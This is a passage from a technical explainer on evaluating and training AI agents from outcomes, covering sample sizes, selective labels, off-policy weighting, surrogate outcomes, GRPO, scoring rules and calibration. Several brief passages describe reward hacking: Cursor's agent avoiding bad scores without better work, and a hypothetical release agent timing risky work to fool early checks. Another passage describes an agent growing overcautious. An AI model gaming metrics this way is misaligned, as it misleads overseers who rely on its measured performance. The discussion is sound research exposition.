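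n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two targets. For 80% and 85% this gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 cases per version. A company that releases twenty changes a week would need 1,800 releases and therefore 90 weeks.

With only 100 releases each, the test would detect the difference about 15% of the time, and the worse version would finish with the better record about as often. The number of cases needed depends most on the size of the gap, which is squared in the formula. It takes about 200 cases per version to tell a rate of 80% from one of 90%, but almost 25,000 to tell 80% from 81%. Rare failures also require many cases, with about 3,800 per version needed to tell an outage rate of 2% from one of 3%.

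These figures apply only if the cases are independent. If one overloaded database brings down ten releases in the same afternoon, the company learns much less than it would from ten separate outages.

Training works with the same noisy results, but without a significance test. Levy examined this with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, a small model was rewarded for coming close to the true answer. In another, the answer was treated as a probability and the reward depended on a random draw, so a problem with the answer 30 counted as 100 with a 30% chance and as 0 otherwise. A third version rewarded only the format. Levy ran the random version twice, with different draws. One run ended close to the result of training on the true answers, and the other close to the result of training on format alone. Two runs are few, but they show how much luck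 in the draws can affect what a model learns from the same problems.

### Outcomes that appear only for the action taken

Collecting more results doesn't help if they all come from one kind of decision. The company sees what happens after it releases a change, but not what would have happened if it had released the changes it held back. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Only released defendants can fail to appear in court, so the data don't show whether the jailed defendants would have appeared. The released defendants aren't a random sample either, because the judge chose them for seeming safe, partly from courtroom impressions that no file records. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) had the same problem in *Human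 Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they compared an algorithm with judges.

Outcomes can be missing for only one kind of decision. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), the statistician Alexander D'Amour recalls working for a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers' decisions. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the repayment record showed which decision was right. When the software would have granted a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record, so the company couldn't check whether the software's decision was better.

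Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solve the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are on record. The algorithm then selects some of these people to jail, starting with those it rates riskiest, until it releases the same share of defendants as a stricter judge. Researchers can then compare the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter judge's without guessing what the people jailed by the lenient judge would have done. The method requires that the judges receive similar cases, and it can't evaluate an algorithm more lenient than the most lenient judge.

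A randomised trial can also show whether AI advice leads engineers to hold fewer sound changes needlessly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) considers trials that give human decision-makers an AI recommendation in randomly chosen cases. Suppose engineers with advice release 400 of 500 changes and 12 fail, while engineers without it release 350 of 500 and 14 fail. The advised engineers released 388 sound changes and the others 336. Because the advice was assigned at random, both groups should have received about the same number of sound changes, so the advised engineers must have needlessly held about 52 fewer. Nobody can tell which changes those were or how many sound changes either group held in total.

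### Reweighting the results

If the company knows how likely each change was to go live, it can correct for the selection. Suppose 200 changes come up in a quarter. 100 are safe changes with a 2% failure rate, and the agent releases 90% of them. The other 100 are risky changes with a 20% failure rate, and the agent releases 10% of them.

| | Safe changes | Risky changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
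| Changes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Released | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Expected failures among those released | 1.8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Weight of each release | 1/0.9 | 1/0.1 | |
| Failures after weighting | 2 | 20 | 22 |

The recorded failure rate is 3.8%, or 3.8 failures in 100 releases. A manager who concluded that the company could safely release everything would be badly wrong, because releasing all 200 changes would cause 22 failures, a rate of 11%. Inverse propensity weighting recovers this figure by weighting each release by the inverse of its probability of being released. Each risky release counts as ten changes, because the agent held nine of every ten risky changes, and the weighted failures total 22 out of 200.

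The general formula estimates how well one policy would do from records that another policy produced. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, write it in essentially this form:

V̂ = (1/N) × Σᵢ [π_t(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_l(aᵢ | sᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here N is the number of recorded cases; sᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ are the situation, action and reward in case i; π_l is the policy that made the recorded decisions; and π_t is the policy being evaluated. In the example, π_t always releases, so its probability is 1 for a release and 0 for a hold. The reward rᵢ is 1 for a failure.

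The correction is right on average but can be far off in any one quarter. Each failure among the ten risky releases counts as 10 of the 200 changes, so one more or one fewer failure moves the estimate by five percentage points.

This weighting also depends on the probabilities being right. The engineer in the previous section heard from the payments team whether the database would be busy, but never wrote it down. If she releases risky changes only in quiet weeks, the ten on record are the ones most likely to succeed, and giving them ten times the weight magnifies the error. The surest remedy is to decide some cases at random and record the probabilities used. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) reports that Netflix chooses pictures at random, with known probabilities, for a small share of its traffic.

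A language model chooses at random, but the probability of its choice is harder to determine than it looks. After the agent has written 600 tokens arguing for a release, the probability of "release" as the last word may be almost 1. The weighting should instead use how often the agent would release this change across all the reports it might have written, and estimating that takes repeated sampling. A random override outside the model is simpler because the company sets its probability directly.

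### Actions that nobody ever takes

Weighting cannot correct for actions that the agent never takes. If the agent never releases a risky change, the record has only 1.8 failures, all from safe changes. Weighting turns them into 2 failures among 200 changes, an estimate of 1% when the true rate is 11%. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the error equals the average reward that the unseen actions would have brought. Here that is half the changes times a failure rate of 20%, or 10 percentage points, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

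The error can also mislead training, because the formula in effect gives every unrecorded action a reward of 0. If rewards run from −1 to 0, that is the best possible score. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which training may then choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, even with unlimited data, because the worse policy takes unrecorded actions 60% of the time. They compare three remedies: forbidding unrecorded actions, predicting their rewards from similar cases, and allowing only policies that seldom take them. The third worked particularly well in their experiments and needed little computation. All three remedies either keep the agent close to past practice or rely on a guess about the rewards of actions outside it.

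Without intervention, this gap in the evidence can also persist, because the model's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) has a small example in which the deployed model accepts only one kind of case, and every case of that kind turns out well. The results seem to confirm the model, but they include no outcomes for the cases it rejects. Similarly, an agent that has learned to avoid all database migrations after a few early outages receives no more penalties, but it also never produces the evidence that would show it had become too cautious.

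Some random exploration is therefore necessary, but if risky changes fail 30% of the time, each exploratory release loses 0.5 on average under the company's rewards. The loss is smaller if the company explores only where it can quickly reverse a release or limit it to a few customers. It should never explore with a change that could destroy data.

Douglas and colleagues study how to use such a budget. If nothing is known about the rewards or the policies to be compared, choosing all actions with equal probability works best in the worst case. With some knowledge, it is better to concentrate on the actions that a promising policy would take. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations gathered that way gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 gathered uniformly. The saving would be far smaller with only two actions, "release" and "hold".

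A company that refuses to explore can still calculate a range for the failure rate if everything were released. In the example where the agent released half of the 200 changes and 3.8 failed, releasing everything would give a failure rate of 1.9% if none of the other 100 failed and 51.9% if all of them did. The range is as wide as the share of changes whose outcomes are unknown. D'Amour recommends bounds of this kind for judging a system that has not yet made live decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive them in general form and show that the results of two live policies together can narrow the range more than either can alone.

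### Early signs of a late outcome

Outcomes may arrive too late to be useful. A week's delay is tolerable for the release agent, because a developer can store its attempts until the results are in. But it may take ten years to find out whether a decision about a company's research programme was right, and by then nobody will be training the same model. The alternative is to use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the late one.

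The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed a way to combine several early measurements into one prediction, called a surrogate index. Older records contain both the early measurements and the final outcome, so a statistician can use them to estimate the expected final outcome for each pattern of early measurements. The new experiment has only the early measurements so far, so the statistician uses that estimate in place of the missing outcome. Their main application was a job-training programme in California, where they used early employment records in place of employment over nine years.

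For the release agent, the early sign might be whether queries had to wait for a locked table on the first day. Suppose that 40% of past releases with such waits led to an outage within the week, compared with 4% of those without. Under the old version of the agent, 10% of releases have first-day waits, and under a new version 5% do. The index predicts an outage rate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4% = 7.6% for the old version and 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.8% for the new one, six days before the actual rates are known.

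The prediction is valid only if the choice of version affects outages solely through the early signs. Statisticians call this the surrogacy assumption. Among releases with the same early signs and the same prior characteristics, the final outcome must not depend on which version made the decision. Formally, P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X), where Y is the final outcome, S the early signs, X what was known beforehand and W the version. The link between early signs and outages must also be the same now as in the old records, and the two versions must receive comparable changes, which random assignment ensures.

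Surrogacy would fail if the new version had learned to schedule the heaviest part of each migration for the third night. The first day of each migration would look calm, so the index would assign it the old 4% risk, but the outages would come later in the week. Nobody could detect this from first-day data, so the company would still have to wait the full week for at least some releases and compare the outages with the prediction.

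## Rewarding a whole trajectory for its outcome

The outcome of a rollout gives the developer a single number for several hundred tokens. Nobody can calculate how that number would change with the weights, as they could with the next-token loss, because the outage happened in a database and not in the model. Feng's *Training LLMs using RL* compares the task to teaching a fifth grader mathematics by marking only her final answers. The teacher nudges every neuron to make everything the student just wrote more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong. Models have learned a great deal of mathematics and programming this way.

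### From one outcome to a change in the weights

The aim is to raise the average reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where R(τ) is the reward for trajectory τ. The weights θ don't affect the reward that a given trajectory earns, but they do affect how often that trajectory occurs. For any probability P, the gradient ∇P equals P × ∇log P. Applying this to the average gives

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) × ∇log P(τ; θ)]

The logarithm turns the product for P(τ) from the first section into a sum, and the terms for the world's responses drop out because they don't contain θ. What remains is the gradient used by REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind:

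∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The trainer samples a trajectory, computes which change to the weights would make each of its actions more likely, multiplies these changes by the reward and takes a small step in the resulting direction. These steps don't require knowing how a database behaves during a migration.

Suppose the release agent had only one weight, z, and released with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At a release rate of 80%, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 for releasing and −0.8 for holding. With a learning rate of 0.1, a quiet release (reward 1) raises z by 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the release rate rises to 80.3%. An outage (reward −4) lowers z by 0.08, and the rate falls to 78.7%. If the true risk is 10%, the agent should release more often, and nine quiet releases and one outage raise z by about 0.10 in total. If the risk is 30%, it should release less often, and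 seven quiet releases and three outages lower z by about 0.10.

### Why trainers subtract a baseline

Suppose the company added 10 to all its rewards, so that a quiet release earned 11, an outage 6 and a hold 10. Its preferences would be the same, but an outage would now make releasing more likely, because 6 is positive. The average gradient would not change, and at a 10% risk it would still be 0.08. But the variance of a single estimate would be about 16.4, so the trainer would need thousands of rollouts to distinguish that gradient from noise.

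Subtracting a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the expected reward, reduces the variance. This doesn't change the average gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action taken. Raising the probability of some actions must lower that of others, so the effects of a constant reward cancel. With a baseline of 10.4, the three rewards become 0.6, −4.4 and −0.4, and the variance falls to 0.09.

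Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual algorithm for language models, gets its baseline from a critic, a second model that predicts the expected reward from each point in a trajectory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the critic takes a lot of memory and computation, because it is typically about as large as the model being trained, and that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. The paper instead proposes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

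### A group of eight rollouts

Suppose the company takes an old change that is known to have caused an outage and runs the agent on it eight times, with a reward of 1 for holding it and 0 for releasing it. Two rollouts hold. GRPO gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The standard deviation here follows the formula in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which divides by the number of rollouts. Some software divides by one fewer, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.

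Every token of a rollout receives the same value. If a successful rollout searched the incident record, misstated the size of the table and then wrote "hold", the search, the mistake and the decision all get +1.73. A failed rollout that made the same useful search gets −0.58 for it. GRPO also limits how much a token's probability can gain or lose from one batch of rollouts, and usually includes a KL penalty.

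This crude sharing of credit works on average because helpful actions appear more often in successful rollouts. Suppose a phrase has no effect on the result and appears in four of the eight rollouts. If one of those four succeeded, the phrase's values add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero. But in 21% of such groups, both successful rollouts happen to contain the phrase, and the total is +2.31. In another 21%, neither does, and the total is −2.31. These errors cancel over many groups. A helpful action gets positive totals more often than negative ones, so its sum grows. Every irrelevant phrase in a long trajectory adds some noise, which methods that divide credit more finely try to reduce.

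When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the group provides no training signal, because each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is worst for the hardest problems, because a model that fails every attempt gets no signal from the problems it has most to learn from.

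Larger groups make this rarer, and Lambert notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results a large weight. A lone success among 64 rollouts gets an advantage of 7.9, while each success gets 1.0 if half the group succeeds. When results depend on chance, this division can also bias the probabilities that a model learns to state.

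The best-known demonstration of the method is R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek's R1 model that had no supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model was rewarded only for reaching the right final answer and following a simple format. Each training step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The model's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it received no specific reward for doing either.

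### How much information an outcome carries

A reward that can take only two values carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. If the chance of success is p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When a model nearly always fails a task, the result of each rollout is predictable and provides little training signal. The last column of this table gives the probability that a group of eight rollouts provides no training signal under GRPO.

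| Chance of success | Bits per rollout, at most | Chance that all eight rollouts get the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |

Pretraining supplies far more information per token than outcome rewards do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the limit at 16 bits per token early in pretraining and estimates about 3 bits for most of it. Reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems yields less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, and on long agent tasks perhaps less than one per million. The essay suggests that training on outcomes therefore produces great skill on the tasks developers choose but much less of the breadth that came with pretraining.

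An experiment in *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, fits these small numbers. It used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, which can supply at most 320,000 bits. The researchers froze the 8 billion weights of a Llama model and trained only an add-on with 3 million weights. This matched the peak performance of training all the weights. By the same count, R1-Zero's whole training run supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

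*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that an outcome reward can change a model a lot with only a few bits of information because all of those bits concern the task. By contrast, most of what a model learns by predicting the tokens of an engineer's report has no bearing on whether the release went well. The essay adds that gains often appear within ten training steps. It also argues that if the number of bits were decisive, fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts would beat reinforcement learning, but in practice it does worse. This last point is less secure. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues described earlier, fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning, although it used a large set of rollouts from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on outcomes.

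The method still depends on what the model can already do, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out. A few bits of reward information can adjust a capable model but can't teach a model a language from scratch.

### Setting a threshold for action

The sizes of the rewards determine how confident a model should be before it acts. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Often there isn't enough information to predict the edit, and a wrong suggestion distracts the programmer. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trained the model to show nothing in such cases.

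In their simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing it is worthwhile only if p is above 25%. At 40% the average reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. In general, if the reward is a for success, −b for failure and 0 for doing nothing, the threshold is b / (a + b). For the release agent this is 4 / (1 + 4), an 80% chance of a quiet week, which matches the 20% limit on outage risk calculated earlier. The model only has to learn which side of the threshold a case falls on, without ever stating a probability.

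The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, as it appears to be, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all the suggestions that disappeared were unwanted. Cursor's actual reward was more complicated and depended on the size of a suggestion, among other things. The results compare the new model only with the previous Tab model, so they don't show whether this training is better than the easier approach of leaving the model unchanged and hiding doubtful suggestions with a separate filter, as GitHub Copilot did in 2022 with a cut-off of 15%.

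The REINFORCE gradient is correct only for actions sampled from the current policy, so Cursor had to keep releasing new versions to users. Each round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. *DeepSeekMath* reports a related result for fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers. Answers from the model's current version worked about as well at first as answers from its starting version, but clearly better later, when the two versions had drifted apart.

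Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, with a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, although the model also found ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Like Tab's acceptances, these measures reflect quick reactions from users, who may not discover a bug in a suggestion until a month after accepting it.

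### New abilities or better use of old ones?

A reward can reinforce only what the model tries, which raises the question of whether training on outcomes gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version did.

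Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On school mathematics problems, the original model found at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 it answered, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, while training on a stronger model's solutions can add them.

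Training can raise a model's score at one attempt while lowering its score at many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Its average at one attempt is 5.5%. With 256 attempts, it almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. Training then raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.1%. The average at one attempt rises to 45%, but the average at 256 attempts falls to 61%. The model can still solve B, but usually not within 256 attempts.

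For the release agent's final choice, pass@k is almost meaningless. Any model that varies between "release" and "hold" will give the better answer at least once in 256 tries, but the company can act on only one answer, so it wants the better one to be more frequent. The dispute matters more for the investigation, where the agent might need a test or a line of reasoning that it would otherwise never produce.

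Several later studies found that training did add new abilities under particular conditions. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), part of a line of work on prolonged training known as ProRL, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual and on more kinds of task. To keep training stable, the researchers periodically reset the earlier version of the model that the KL penalty measures distance from. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains alone don't show that the model learned new solutions, since they could also come from using old ones more often.

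*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested reinforcement learning in a controlled setting where the researchers knew what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42% on tasks slightly harder than those in pretraining, but brought no gain on tasks that pretraining had already covered or that were much too hard. New abilities can also be combinations of old ones. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model learned the component skills through fine-tuning, then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. It scored 36.9% on the hardest test of generalization, compared with 10.5% for a model fine-tuned directly on examples of the combined task.

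Cai and colleagues tried to train models to solve problems on which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the limits of what a model could solve, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about twenty problems near those limits, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 points above the original models' score. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it ended 0.5 points below, which supports Yue and colleagues. Much of the gain may come from the stronger model's solutions, so the study shows how well rewards work in combination with a few demonstrations, not how well they work alone.

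*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory, using a simplified language model for which each prompt has one correct response. If the original model produces that response with probability α, the number of rewards that training needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, which is manageable when α is 1%. But if the original model does no better than guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. With two options for each of 30 tokens, a guess at the whole response is right about once in a billion attempts. If each token were checked as the model wrote it, about 60 guesses would be enough, which is one reason researchers are interested in process rewards.

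Easier tasks can also help a model learn harder ones. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a very small model that is given the jumbled links of two chains and a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain that the starting point is on. The reward depends only on the final answer. They prove that if enough training examples start near the end of a chain, the model learns to follow the links one by one, and that this works on longer chains too. Without these easy examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow. For the release agent, this suggests including old changes that a single search of the incident record would settle, as well as hard ones.

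Together, the studies suggest that outcome rewards can extend a model's abilities step by step from things it already does occasionally, but do little to teach it things it never does. Yue and colleagues' results come from short training runs on models that are small by current standards, so they don't show a limit of the method itself.

### Tasks that allow many attempts

All of this assumes that the model can try the same task repeatedly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that being able to retry a task matters as much as having an outcome to check. He calls a task "grindable" if a developer can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that always restarts from the same state. In programming, for example, a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the code.

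Patel uses this to explain why models had improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites than at programming. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that all practised the same checkout. Developers can build copies of popular sites. This takes a lot of work, though Patel expects coding models to take it over. No such copy exists for starting a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the events with one action changed to see what made the difference.

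Patel also sets out the main reply, that models may not need to practise every task. AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skills, such as recovering from mistakes over weeks of work, that carry over to tasks without a simulator. Patel regards this as an open question. Cursor's Tab can learn from real users, whose work nobody can restart, because it handles over 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. That volume makes up for the lack of repeats, but few decisions occur on that scale.

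The release agent's company can release a change only once, so GRPO can't compare eight live outcomes for it. The company could instead use REINFORCE with a baseline from similar past changes, but at twenty releases a week it would need about 5,000 years to collect as many rollouts as R1-Zero had. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports strong gains on the scale of ten training steps, but even ten steps of R1-Zero's size would take the company nearly five years.

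With a full-size copy of the payment database and recorded traffic, the agent could try the same migration hundreds of times in a day. Patel imagines that future models could build such practice environments themselves, but notes that the world is much harder to simulate than a board game. The rewards would depend on what the copy includes. If it leaves out the monthly payroll run, which triples the load on the real database, the agent could succeed in hundreds of practice runs and learn to release a migration that would fail on payday.

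## Rewarding a model for the probabilities it states

The company's rewards train the agent to release a change when the chance of a quiet week is above 80%. If the company decides that an outage is twice as bad as it had assumed, the threshold rises to 89% and the agent has to be trained again. If the agent also stated the risk of an outage, an engineer could compare it with any threshold. But the company can't tell from one quiet week whether "10%" was the right risk to state, so it needs a reward that is highest, on average, when the agent states honest probabilities.

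### Why right-or-wrong rewards pay for guessing

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else doesn't reward a model for admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. "I don't know" earns 0, and a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average, so a model does best by always guessing. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong marking and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

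"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. By the threshold formula given earlier for Cursor's suggestions, answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. A target of 80% gives a penalty of 4, the same as the company's penalty for an outage. This discourages wild guesses, but like the company's rewards, it only teaches a model to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below a threshold.

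Right-or-wrong rewards also push probabilities to extremes. Suppose the agent has to predict whether a week will be quiet. The true probability is p, and the agent answers "quiet" in a share q of its rollouts. Its average reward is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The average reward is a straight line in q with slope 2p − 1. If p is 70%, the average reward is highest when the agent answers "quiet" every time, just as it is when p is 99%. Having the agent state a probability doesn't help if the reward is 1 minus the distance between that probability and the result (1 or 0), because the average reward has the same formula.

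### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a score for probabilities whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief. The best-known one is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If q is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (q − y)², and lower is better. For an event with true probability p, the expected score is

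p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot affect the second term, which comes from the event's uncertainty. The first term is smallest when q = p. For an event with a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30.

The log score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the slope of this in q is

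−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q)

which is zero only at q = p. The log score is the next-token loss from pretraining applied to a yes-or-no event. This helps explain why models that have only been pretrained often state reasonable probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model's probabilities matched its success rate well, and note that later reinforcement learning can move a model away from this.

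The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster that states 99.9% for an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 6.9, on a scale with no maximum. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) train on the sum of the two. The log score strongly corrects confident mistakes, and the Brier score keeps a few wrongly labelled examples from dominating training.

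Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Researchers usually measure it with expected calibration error (ECE). They group forecasts into bins by stated probability, often ten bins, and find the gap between the average stated probability and the actual frequency in each. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If an agent states 90% in fifty cases and is right in forty of them, and states 60% in another fifty and is right in thirty, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05.

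A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In the earlier example, 100 changes have a 10% risk of an outage and 100 have a 30% risk. An agent that states 20% for all of them has an ECE of about zero, but at a risk of 20% the company gains nothing on average by releasing. An agent that correctly states 10% and 30% lets the company release the first hundred, for an average total reward of 50, and hold the rest. Unlike ECE, the expected Brier score distinguishes the two agents, at 0.16 and 0.15, although the gap looks small compared with what the better forecasts are worth to the company.

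### How GRPO makes forecasts overconfident

A trainer can use the negative Brier score as the reward in reinforcement learning, as *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) does for forecasts of real events. But a proper score like this one doesn't guarantee honest probabilities, because the training algorithm can distort it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO distorts the score when it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards.

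The reason is easiest to see when the rollouts in a group differ only a little. Suppose they state probabilities close to q, with standard deviation s, and one rollout states a probability higher than the average by a small amount d. All the rollouts share the same outcome, because the event happens only once. Before the division, that rollout's advantage is about 2(1 − q)d if the event happens and −2qd if it doesn't. On average this is

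p × 2(1 − q)d − (1 − p) × 2qd = 2(p − q)d

Training therefore raises the stated probability when it is below p, lowers it when it is above p, and stops at q = p.

The standard deviation of the group's rewards is about 2(1 − q)s if the event happens and 2qs if it doesn't. Dividing by it turns the two advantages into d/s and −d/s, and the average becomes

p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (2p − 1)d/s

The update no longer depends on the stated probability q, so it doesn't stop when q = p. If the event has a 70% chance, training pushes the forecast up towards 100%, and if it has a 30% chance, down towards 0%. The factor 2p − 1 is also the slope of the right-or-wrong reward, so the division has turned a proper score back into one that rewards guessing the more likely outcome.

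For example, suppose the true probability is 70%, and half the rollouts state 69% and half 71%. If the event happens, the higher forecast gets an advantage of +0.006. If it doesn't, the higher forecast gets −0.014. These balance on average, because 0.7 × 0.006 = 0.3 × 0.014. After the division, the advantages become +1 and −1, so the higher forecast's average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Bereket and Leskovec used the log score as the reward and compared GRPO with PPO and with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), whose baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. They also ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen chance of a "yes", and a minimal model that only picked a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. In the second,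 the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes, and the outcomes came from real laboratory results.

| Method | ECE, artificial questions | ECE, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
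| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

On the artificial questions, GRPO moved the stated probability for every category to 1% or 99%, whichever was nearer its true rate. A rate chosen at random is on average 25 percentage points from the nearer end of the scale, so complete overconfidence would produce an ECE of about 0.24. Accuracy was almost the same for all four methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the gene experiment, GRPO's validation score began to fall early, but the researchers tested it at the same late point as the other methods to see where it would end up. Stopping earlier would probably have reduced the error.

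Leaving out the division fixes this. The result is, on average, the true advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of rollouts in the group. With four rollouts, this makes each update a quarter smaller without changing its direction. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) describes a recipe with another option, which is to divide by a standard deviation taken across many questions. This should do less harm because the divisor hardly depends on how any one event turned out.

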